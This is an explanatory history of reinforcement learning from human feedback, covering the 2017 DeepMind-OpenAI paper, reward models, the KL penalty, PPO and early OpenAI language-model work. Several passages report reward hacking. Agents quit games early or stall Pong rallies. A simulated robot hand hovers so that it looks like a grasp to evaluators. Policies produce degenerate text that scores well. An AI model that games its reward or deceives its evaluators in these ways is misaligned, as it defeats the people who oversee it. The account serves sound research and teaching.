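# How reinforcement learning from human feedback spread from its 2017 origins to every frontier lab

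## Training a model from human comparisons, and how a method's route can be traced

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare the model's outputs and mark the better ones, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the model then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in its modern form in 2017, using it on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI later applied it to language models, which write text by predicting one word fragment at a time, and the method became famous in late 2022 with the company's chatbot ChatGPT. The other developers of leading models have since adopted it or a similar method.

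RLHF is now one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after its first training on raw text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into imitating example answers, learning from human preferences (where RLHF dominates), and learning from verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct.

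### Goals that are easier to recognise than to specify

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule that turns behaviour into a number, the reward, and an algorithm makes high-reward behaviour more frequent. This works well when the task already supplies a number, as in a video game with a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of robot tasks for which such a rule is hard to write. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to calculate from them whether a table is clean. A rough approximation is risky because the algorithm optimises the rule as written. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect cases where this went wrong, including agents that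 quit a game early to avoid losing points, a problem that a person watching would have spotted at once.

One way around this is to show the machine what to do. But that requires someone who can do the task well, and a learner that imitates has trouble getting better than its teacher. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. People may also have no practical way to demonstrate a task for a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Judging two attempts is much easier than demonstrating the task.

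Text has the same difficulty. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure for summaries, counts overlap with a human-written summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) cites criticism that ROUGE tracks human judgement poorly. The paper also criticises pure imitation, which treats a made-up fact and a harmless synonym as the same kind of error.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first had labellers, the people paid to judge outputs, grade them from 1 to 10. Two good labellers would use the scale differently, and their grades drifted as the model changed during training, so the team switched to having them compare outputs and pick the best.

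### From pretrained model to reward model

The process starts with a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert gave one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The model has the knowledge but hasn't learned to answer and then stop.

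Supervised fine-tuning gives it that habit. Labellers write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model trains to imitate those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the first of three steps in building InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. Most later descriptions of the pipeline follow that paper's version.

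Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a labeller compares them. The format has varied. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) notes that OpenAI's researchers went from a choice among four outputs in 2019 to pairs in 2020. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. Because a ranking orders every pair within it, each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

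These comparisons train the reward model. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model in which a new last layer outputs a single number, a score for the whole answer. To connect scores with choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

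Suppose the two outputs score 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the labeller picks the first output. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. A gap of 1.0 corresponds to a lead of about 174 Elo points.

Training then penalises the reward model according to how improbable it made the labeller's actual choice:

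loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the labeller picked the first output, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picked the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards the opposite order. Training on tens of thousands of comparisons produces a network that can score answers no labeller has seen.

The formula depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and each team has to choose its own zero point. It also implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, which is false. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

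### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

In the last step, the language model (called the policy in reinforcement learning) writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. No human needs to be involved, so the policy can train on far more answers than people could label.

A policy trained only to maximise the reward model's score will, with enough optimisation, find strange text that scores highly. The reward model has learned from fairly normal text, so its scores for strange text are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues showed this using a classifier that detects positive product reviews as a stand-in reward. Their policy produced text like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

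The remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as:

R = r − β log(π/π₀).

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy's current probability of producing the output, π₀ is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, an output might have a score of 1.2 and a log-ratio of 2, meaning the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write it. With β = 0.1, the deduction is 0.2 and the policy receives a reward of 1.0. The deduction is called the KL penalty because the log-ratio, averaged over everything the policy writes, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

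Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the text the reward model was trained on.

The choice of β makes a large difference. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. They also give the optimal policy under the penalty, which assigns each output a probability proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). If two outputs are equally likely under the starting model and their scores differ by 0.2, this policy favours the higher-scoring one by 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.1 and by nearly 800 to 1 at β = 0.03. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum.

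The algorithm that adjusts the policy in OpenAI's language-model work is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In outline it goes like this:

- Sample: the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
- Score: each answer gets its penalised reward, and a further network estimates what reward was to be expected.
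- Nudge: the algorithm raises the probability of the words in answers that beat the expectation and lowers it for the rest.
- Limit: once a word's probability has moved by a set proportion, typically 20%, in the rewarded direction, moving it further earns nothing. Then the policy writes a fresh batch.

The algorithm performs much better with the limit. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of it on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best result. The version with the 20% limit averaged 0.82. The version with no limit or penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random, mainly because it did very badly on one task. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of teaching documentation, warns that even with the limit a policy can move too far in one update, and the accompanying code stops an update early when that happens.

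PPO limits how much the policy can change in a single update, but the limit resets with each batch, so the policy could still end up far from where it started after hundreds of batches. The KL penalty, which is easily confused with this limit, is always based on the policy's distance from the original starting model. Later algorithms, including direct preference optimization and GRPO, leave out parts of this training setup.

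### Four routes into a laboratory

A laboratory can come to use a method like this in four ways. It can hire someone who worked on the method elsewhere, or have such a person as a founder. Its staff can build the method from published papers, with no such person known to have joined. It can get the method through shared data, code or suppliers. Or its researchers can invent the method independently.

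Methods are sometimes invented independently. Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups, with Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng as first authors, with separately introducing reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. Christiano and colleagues write that the algorithm in their 2017 paper follows the same basic approach as Akrour's later papers, so it was not a third independent invention. A less clear case is from 2019, when Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a summarisation model on human ratings at about the same time as OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues call this concurrent work, and it probably was, but concurrent work is a weaker kind of independence when both groups have read the same earlier papers, because they can easily take the same next step.

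Suppliers are the least visible route by which the method could spread. OpenAI's 2019 experiments relied on Scale AI, a company that organises labellers. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Scale significantly changed its usual quality checks to handle subjective judgements, testing freelancers on questions where trusted labellers already agreed and dropping those who did badly. OpenAI used Scale again for its 2020 work on summaries and for InstructGPT. A later customer could have bought some of that experience without reading a paper or hiring a researcher, but proving that one did would require evidence from inside the companies.

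### What each kind of evidence can prove

Author lists are the easiest evidence to collect. The 2017 paper lists Jan Leike at DeepMind, and the later InstructGPT paper, which also used the method, names him as one of two team leads at OpenAI. His move does not explain why OpenAI had the method, because Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, was already there.

A shared author doesn't show who did the engineering, either. According to a footnote in the 2020 summarisation paper, the order of the first four names is random, two more people worked on the project full-time for most of its length, and Christiano led the team. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, is also listed as an author, but the footnote doesn't describe his part. His authorship makes it very likely that he understood the method, but doesn't show whether he could have rebuilt it alone.

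The dates of researchers' job moves help narrow down a method's route further. A footnote to the InstructGPT paper says that Amanda Askell and Christiano did their work on it at OpenAI and had since moved to Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, respectively, so both left before the paper appeared in 2022. But Askell is not marked as a primary author, so the footnote is better evidence of contact between OpenAI and Anthropic than of a transfer of code or working knowledge.

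Acknowledgements show contacts that author lists miss. Ziegler and colleagues thank Jared Kaplan (another future co-founder of Anthropic) and Leike for comments on the 2019 paper. So both knew something about the work by then, but their comments aren't evidence that they helped build the system the paper describes.

Ouyang and colleagues write that their methodology follows the 2019 and 2020 papers, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a mention in a list of related work. But it doesn't show that the cited papers were enough to reproduce the method. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarisation results from outside the company and documented more than 20 details that a team has to settle. For instance, if the marker for the end of an answer is also used to pad short answers, training ignores it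 and the model may never learn to stop. Their larger models beat the small one that OpenAI had released. However, they had OpenAI's comparisons and code to work from, and they chose summarisation partly because other outsiders had found the InstructGPT pipeline hard to reproduce. Their work shows that papers, code and data together were enough for summarisation by 2024, but not whether papers alone would have been enough for a chatbot a few years earlier.

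Papers that use a method sometimes cite a source other than the paper that introduced it. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) used PPO at DeepMind in the same month that the PPO paper appeared. It cites a 2016 conference tutorial by Pieter Abbeel and John Schulman for the algorithm, and takes further modifications from code that Schulman had made public. PPO had therefore reached DeepMind through a talk and a code repository before the PPO paper was published.

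Matching technical details can be stronger evidence than any of this, provided the details are odd enough. A KL penalty is not odd enough, because Ziegler and colleagues took theirs from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, and another laboratory could have done the same. Arbitrary choices are better evidence. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and the InstructGPT team did the same with labellers' example answers. Mistakes are better evidence still. Huang and colleagues found that the 2020 paper misprints the formula for the reward model's random starting weights, giving 1/(d + 1) where the code has 1/√(d + 1), with d being the width of the network. A team that used the misprinted value almost certainly worked from the paper. The correct value would be weaker evidence, since scaling by a square root is a common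 default.

The remaining source is testimony from the people involved, who can explain what isn't in any paper, such as who wrote the training code or what a new colleague already knew on the first day. But they may misremember, want to protect their reputations, or be bound by confidentiality agreements. Testimony is most convincing when it includes dates and names that someone else can check.

All of these methods depend on what laboratories and their staff make public, which biases the results toward well-known researchers, whose moves between laboratories are usually recorded. An engineer's move may leave no public record. A laboratory that appears to have learned the method from papers may therefore have hired someone who had worked on it elsewhere without being named as an author.

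## DeepMind and OpenAI teach agents from comparisons, 2015 to 2018

Researchers were training agents, programs that act in an environment, on human judgements well before 2017. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict those signals. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that TAMER also learned a reward function from real people, but they say its algorithm is less similar to theirs than those in some other earlier work. TAMER's tasks were simple enough for an agent to learn quickly, whereas an Atari game can take thousands of hours of play, more than a person could watch.

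The 2017 team took their way of asking for feedback from Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who in 2012 proposed showing a person two stretches of behaviour and asking which is better. Wilson's group, however, assumed that the person had a target behaviour in mind, estimated it by Bayesian inference, and did no reinforcement learning. They simulated the human answers in their experiments and assumed they could put the system into any state. The 2017 team couldn't do the latter, so their two clips usually began from different situations, and a labeller might have to compare a standing robot with one that had already fallen.

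The overall loop follows 2012 and 2014 papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues. Akrour's group worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous ones, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features. The 2017 tasks included robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and games with no hand-written features, so the team used neural networks for both the policy and the reward. They also had people compare short clips instead of whole attempts, which let them collect about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group using less than 10 times as much human time.

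The authors described their main contribution as scale. Their work is also connected to inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from demonstrations and which Stanford researchers had used to teach a model helicopter stunts. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian, who wrote a popular book on AI alignment, calls the 2017 paper a key link between the helicopter work and modern research. The paper dealt with goals that people can recognise but can't demonstrate.

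### Why the team used real people

Paul Christiano had been writing about this kind of training since 2015 out of an interest in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He later said that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He expected the basic method to fail once people could no longer judge an AI system's work, so his longer-term plan was to study fixes in which other AI systems help the judges. But those fixes also involve learning from expensive feedback, and few people were interested in repairing a method they thought was impractical.

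When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered a more cautious experiment in which a program would supply the comparisons. This would have shown, without paying anyone for judgements, that the method needed few enough of them to be affordable. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using human feedback immediately would be more compelling. The published paper includes experiments with both, and uses the program's comparisons as a benchmark for the human ones.

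Christiano told TIME that the team picked simulated robots and games because deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, worked best in those two areas. That made them a sensible first test, because if training failed, the team could be fairly sure that the feedback was to blame. Both areas also have true rewards, so the team could hide the reward from the agent and still use it to measure how well the agent did.

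Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that many people at OpenAI doubted anyone could do concrete safety work yet, and that he had also hoped the paper would change their minds. Some came to agree that safety research could look like this, while others replied that it was ordinary machine learning with no obvious bearing on much more capable systems.

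### How two laboratories came to write one paper

In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due within weeks. Amodei told Wiblin that the joint work with DeepMind was partly meant to get the two organisations working together. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and thought a race between laboratories was less likely if their staff were friends and worked together. He didn't name the founders, but Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, co-wrote the paper.

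DeepMind announced the work on 12 June 2017, and OpenAI followed a day later. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, presented it as the first results of a wider collaboration on technical safety, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also announced plans to continue. Jan Leike had co-written a workshop paper in 2016 on agents that are penalized for observing their reward. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said the collaboration had only just started, follow-up work was under way, and he wanted the two laboratories to work more closely.

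It isn't clear from these accounts who proposed the project or how the two sides divided the engineering, but some details suggest that OpenAI ran much of it. Christiano describes it as a project he took up on joining OpenAI. The instructions for contractors tell them to contact "@tom" on Slack if the clips run out. This is presumably Tom Brown, whom DeepMind's announcement places at OpenAI, though the conference version by Christiano and colleagues lists him at Google Brain. John Schulman of OpenAI, who led the work on PPO, told Manke, a writer at UC Berkeley, that the paper was the first version resembling OpenAI's current method, and called it "a paper from OpenAI".

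However they divided the work, both laboratories had authors on the paper, so neither had to learn the method from the other's publications or hire someone who knew it.

### Three processes running at once

The agent starts out acting at random. Three processes then run side by side, none of them waiting for the others to finish:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
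2. The system picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The reward model, which the team called a reward predictor, trains on the answers collected so far. The first process then uses the updated version.

People judge whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every moment. The team connected the two by adding up the predicted reward over a clip and applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals:

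P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σ r over A) / [exp(Σ r over A) + exp(Σ r over B)].

Each Atari clip lasted 25 steps, so if the reward model gives clip A an average of 0.04 per step and clip B an average of 0, their totals are 1.0 and 0. The formula then gives a 73% chance that the person picks A, which the team's 10% allowance for random answers lowers to 71%. Over many comparisons, moments that often appear in preferred clips get higher rewards. A tie counts as half a preference for each clip, and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell".

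The team trained an ensemble of three reward predictors, each on its own random sample of people's answers, and averaged their normalised outputs. To choose which comparisons to ask for, the system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent people the ones on which the predictors disagreed most, because a comparison should add little information if all three already predict the same answer. But disagreement is a crude measure of how informative a comparison is, and on some tasks the agents did worse with it than with pairs chosen at random.

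The rate of questions was highest at the start of training and then fell. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used behaviour from the untrained, random policy, and the rate of questions had halved after two million steps. In the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers so that older ones wouldn't outweigh feedback on the agent's current behaviour.

The team had to keep the true reward hidden from the agent. The standard robot simulations end an attempt when the robot falls over, and the agent could learn from this that falling matters, so the team removed those endings. Atari games show the score on the screen, so the team blacked it out.

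The labellers were mostly contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. They got one or two sentences about each task, and for Atari they first had to play the game for five minutes. The instructions told them to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got into that situation. This partly dealt with the problem of comparing clips that start from different situations. A typical answer took three to five seconds.

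The team's method lacked some parts of the later language-model recipe. Instead of PPO, the team used two older algorithms to train the policy, trust region policy optimization (a forerunner of PPO) for the robots and advantage actor-critic for the games. They also had no KL penalty, which later helped preserve a pretrained language model's behaviour, because their agents started by acting at random and had no behaviour worth preserving.

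### Results on robots and games

The team tried eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a four-legged body run. With 700 comparisons, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, they did slightly better than the true-reward agents. The team guessed that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes it easier to learn from.

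Depending on the task, comparisons from people ranged from half as useful as comparisons generated from the official reward to equally useful. The exception was the four-legged robot task, where comparisons from people were clearly better. Labellers were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

Atari was harder. The people made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results varied a lot across the seven games.

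| Game | Result compared with training on the game's own score |
| --- | --- |
| BeamRider, Pong | The program's comparisons matched it or came close, with as few as 3,300 |
| Seaquest | The program's comparisons nearly matched it in the end, but learning was slower |
| Qbert | Same as Seaquest with the program's comparisons; with people's, the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | The program's comparisons never matched it, though the agents improved substantially |
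| Enduro | People's comparisons beat it |

On most games, human feedback worked about as well as the program's, or slightly worse. It often did about as well as feedback from the program with 40% fewer comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and contractors working in bursts, so that too many answers covered the same stage of training. In Qbert, the short clips may have been too confusing to judge.

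In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting at random almost never overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the score. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which was enough for the agent to start learning.

Leike and colleagues wrote in DeepMind's announcement that the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout, but the paper reports Breakout scores of 20, or 50 with enough of the program's labels. The evidence on human feedback is more limited than the evidence on the method as a whole. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs, and one author gave the feedback on two of the eight robotics tasks.

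In the more interesting experiments, the researchers taught behaviours for which no reward existed, and gave the feedback themselves. They used 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. They used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro car to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

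OpenAI also tried writing a reward for the backflip by hand. This took two hours, about twice as long as giving the feedback. The formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that included the robot's height and two other weighted terms. It worked, but the backflip looked clumsier than the one learned from feedback. Someone else might have written a better formula, so one comparison doesn't prove much, but it shows that feedback was competitive on a task that a programmer could specify with some effort.

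### Was human feedback affordable?

A footnote in the paper addresses the sceptics' objection about cost. A day of training on an Atari game cost about $25 in rented computing. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours of human work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

So labour and computing cost about the same. Christiano and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of labels was already bringing diminishing returns, since even free labels would have cut the total cost by only about 60%. The reward model reduced human interaction by a factor of roughly 1,000 compared with having a person reward the agent directly. Even 5,500 comparisons covered only about half a percent of what an Atari agent did during training.

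The estimate covers comparisons that people can make in a few seconds without expertise. It excludes the researchers' time and the cost of failed runs. Judging a long answer to a medical question would cost far more per comparison. Still, the estimate was a fairly convincing reply to the claim that the approach was impractical.

The team also tested comparisons against numerical scores by training a version of the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip, a better score than any person could give. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better, probably because rewards there vary so widely in size that they are hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently ahead. Comparing clips also worked much better than comparing single frames. People need a moment to work out what they are looking at, so a slightly longer clip takes little extra time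 to judge and gives much more information.

### Endless rallies in Pong

In another test, the team collected all the labels at the start of training. Agents trained this way did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Leike explained the cause to Wiblin and Harris. As the agent learns, it reaches situations that the reward model has never seen, but the model still gives confident scores. Some of these scores are too high by accident, and training pushes the agent towards those situations. If people are still giving feedback, they will mark the odd behaviour down, which will correct the reward model. Leike thought detecting unfamiliar situations automatically might also help, but the team hadn't tried it.

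Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to continue during training. The KL penalty in OpenAI's later language-model work addresses the same weakness.

Continued feedback does not help when the person giving it is mistaken. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead it learned to hover in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle, and the evaluators approved. The reward model had correctly predicted what people would say. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. It is much less clear how to fix such a problem when nobody has noticed it.

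### Demonstrations and reward modelling

The two laboratories published their follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in late 2018. Borja Ibarz of DeepMind was the first author. He worked on it with Leike, Legg and Tobias Pohlen at DeepMind and with Amodei and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI. Irving was by then building OpenAI's language-model team.

In the original design, an agent that starts by acting at random may never do anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game famous for this problem, the player has to get past several hazards before scoring, and a person comparing two clips of aimless jumping can't teach the agent much. Ibarz and colleagues therefore gave the agent recordings of people playing. It first learned to imitate them, then improved by reinforcement learning on a reward model trained from comparisons. The recordings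 also supplied some comparisons without anyone having to judge them, because the researchers assumed that a clip of the human player was better than a clip of the agent.

They tested this on nine Atari games without showing the agent the score. Combining comparisons with imitation beat imitation alone on seven games and outperformed the human players on two, so comparisons can help an agent surpass the people it learns from.

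Ibarz and colleagues also reproduced the Pong failure in a more severe form. They froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. On some games the reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. The frozen model had been trained on plenty of good play, so a lack of early training can't explain the failure. It had learned to score the behavior that the first agent produced during training, and the second agent behaved differently.

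At about the same time, Leike, Legg, Miljan Martic and three co-authors set out a longer plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. "Reward modeling" was their name for the general approach. The plan assumes that a machine can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

The second assumption seems to hold for backflips but is doubtful for a lot of valuable work. Someone who wants an AI system to write a novel, for example, would have to read every draft to compare them. The paper proposed recursive reward modelling to address this. Researchers would first train helper agents on narrower tasks that a person can judge, such as summarising a plot or checking the prose. The person would then use those helpers to compare novels, and researchers would train the novel-writing agent on the resulting judgements. That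 agent might in turn help people judge something harder.

This is close to what Christiano had wanted from the start. His proposal, iterated amplification, also has people judge difficult work with the help of AI systems. Both approaches have the same weakness. A helper may have faults that its evaluators missed, and those faults then affect every judgement it assists with. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" acknowledges this and other unsolved problems, including reward hacking and the amount of feedback needed.

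AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes Leike's four years at DeepMind as work on RLHF and recursive reward modelling. He moved to OpenAI in early 2021. The 2018 plan contained no new experiments, and the results it relied on came mostly from Atari games and simulated robots, where a person can usually tell within seconds which of two clips is better.

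## OpenAI applies the method to language models, 2018 to 2020

After the 2017 paper, Christiano planned to repeat the experiment with language models, which he considered the most important setting for studying alignment. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who went on to lead OpenAI's work on the GPT models, had already helped him build a prototype using LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older kind of language model soon replaced by transformers. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano still hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of iterated amplification by about the end of that year. He later judged both estimates about 2.5 times too optimistic.

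Geoffrey Irving also joined OpenAI in mid-2017. He wanted to start with RLHF and eventually move beyond it to debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. By Christiano's account, Irving was the more convinced of the two that they should work on language. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team first had to build a lot of infrastructure because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, its second large language model.

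The team finished its first project in September 2019, with the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 one, and Irving had worked on the Atari follow-up with DeepMind. This overlap within OpenAI is enough to explain how the method moved from games to language.

### Picking the best of four

The team gave four tasks to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In the first two, the model continued a short book excerpt by 24 tokens (words or word fragments), and labellers picked the continuation that was most "positive and happy" or most "vividly descriptive". In the third, it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the fourth, it summarised posts from Reddit, where people often add a short summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read").

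Labellers chose among four outputs, because reading the prompt takes time and a choice among four gets more information out of each reading. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to this case:

P(A chosen) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + exp(r(D))].

If A scores 1.2 and the other three score 0.2 each, the reward model gives A a 48% chance of being chosen, compared with 73% against a single alternative. The loss follows from this probability as before.

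In a preliminary test, the team replaced the human labeller with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which always picked the continuation it rated most positive. A smaller version of GPT-2 trained with 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores.

Real labellers had to make far fewer choices. After 5,000 choices, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model to the untuned one 86% of the time for descriptive writing and 88% for positive writing. Increasing the number of choices to 20,000 made no clear difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed little data because a pretrained model already knows a lot about sentiment, as Radford had found in 2017 with a model that learned to classify reviews from very few examples.

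OpenAI also compared the model trained on people's choices with one trained on the review classifier. Labellers preferred the first in 77% of cases. The result is useful because an existing classifier needs no new human labels, and a reader might reasonably have expected it to be good enough for a task as simple as writing cheerful text.

### The penalty and its origin in computer-generated music

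In the style tasks, the KL penalty was part of the task definition. The labellers judged style, so the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A fixed penalty strength β caused a practical problem. Two runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks the team therefore chose the distance they wanted and let a simple controller adjust β during training:

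e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

The target for positive writing was 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). If the policy has drifted to 15 nats, the relative error is 0.5, the limit cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes about 35 steps to double, so the controller corrects drift gradually. A divergence of 10 nats over 24 tokens means that a typical token is about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model.

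The penalty itself came from outside OpenAI. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, had developed it for music in work supported by Google Brain and MIT. They had a network trained on melodies from 30,000 songs that wandered and kept repeating notes. They wrote rules of music theory as a reward, but the rules were an incomplete description of good music, and they wanted to keep what the network had learned from real songs. So they froze a copy of the network and trained another to maximise

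(average reward) / c − KL(new network, frozen copy).

Multiplying through by c gives the average reward minus c times the KL divergence, so c is the same as OpenAI's β. Jaques and colleagues in turn drew on KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues a reward but is penalised for any departure from a default behaviour.

The method worked well on melodies. The share of notes in excessively repeated stretches fell from 63% to almost zero, and people recruited online preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the music rules alone, with no term for staying close to the data, ended up choosing notes that were essentially random as measured by the frozen copy. In a second experiment, on strings of letters that represent molecules, the model learned to collect reward by writing the letter N repeatedly or by writing a very long chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers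 had to patch the reward by hand.

In 2019 Jaques, Gu and mostly new co-authors applied the approach to dialogue, learning from implicit signs of what people liked in a conversation. Ziegler and colleagues cite both papers as the source of their penalty, but OpenAI used a different algorithm, PPO. Jaques's group had used variants of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next step. Nobody from either Jaques paper co-wrote OpenAI's paper or is thanked in it, so the penalty most likely reached OpenAI through publication.

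### Smart copiers

Summaries were much harder. The main models used 60,000 choices, which the team collected online, with labellers judging the policy's latest outputs while it was still training. The team retrained the reward model 19 times during this process. The 2017 system had worked in a similar way, and there was good reason to keep the approach, since the agents had done badly in Pong when all the feedback came at the start.

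The labellers' verdicts on the resulting model were odd.

| The fine-tuned model compared with | Preferred on Reddit posts | Preferred on news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

A 96% win rate against human summaries is implausibly high for a model of this size, and it is hard to reconcile with the model's loss to a rule that copies the first three sentences.

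The explanation was that the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied 71% of its sentences whole from the original when summarizing Reddit posts, and 98% when summarizing news articles. It was fairly good at choosing which sentences to copy. Its summaries of Reddit posts opened with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a word like "hi" or "hey". Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers", though they noted that untuned GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so the models may have learned nothing from the reward model except to copy.

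The copying may have been a reasonable response to the instructions, which told labellers to penalise false statements and didn't mention copying. Copying is the easiest way for a weak model to avoid saying anything false. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying model was accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news. Untuned GPT-2 was accurate in 6 on each, and the model trained to imitate human summaries in 8 and 19. The imitation model's errors often came from swapping names or running sentences together. Untuned GPT-2 already copied occasionally and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced the habit.

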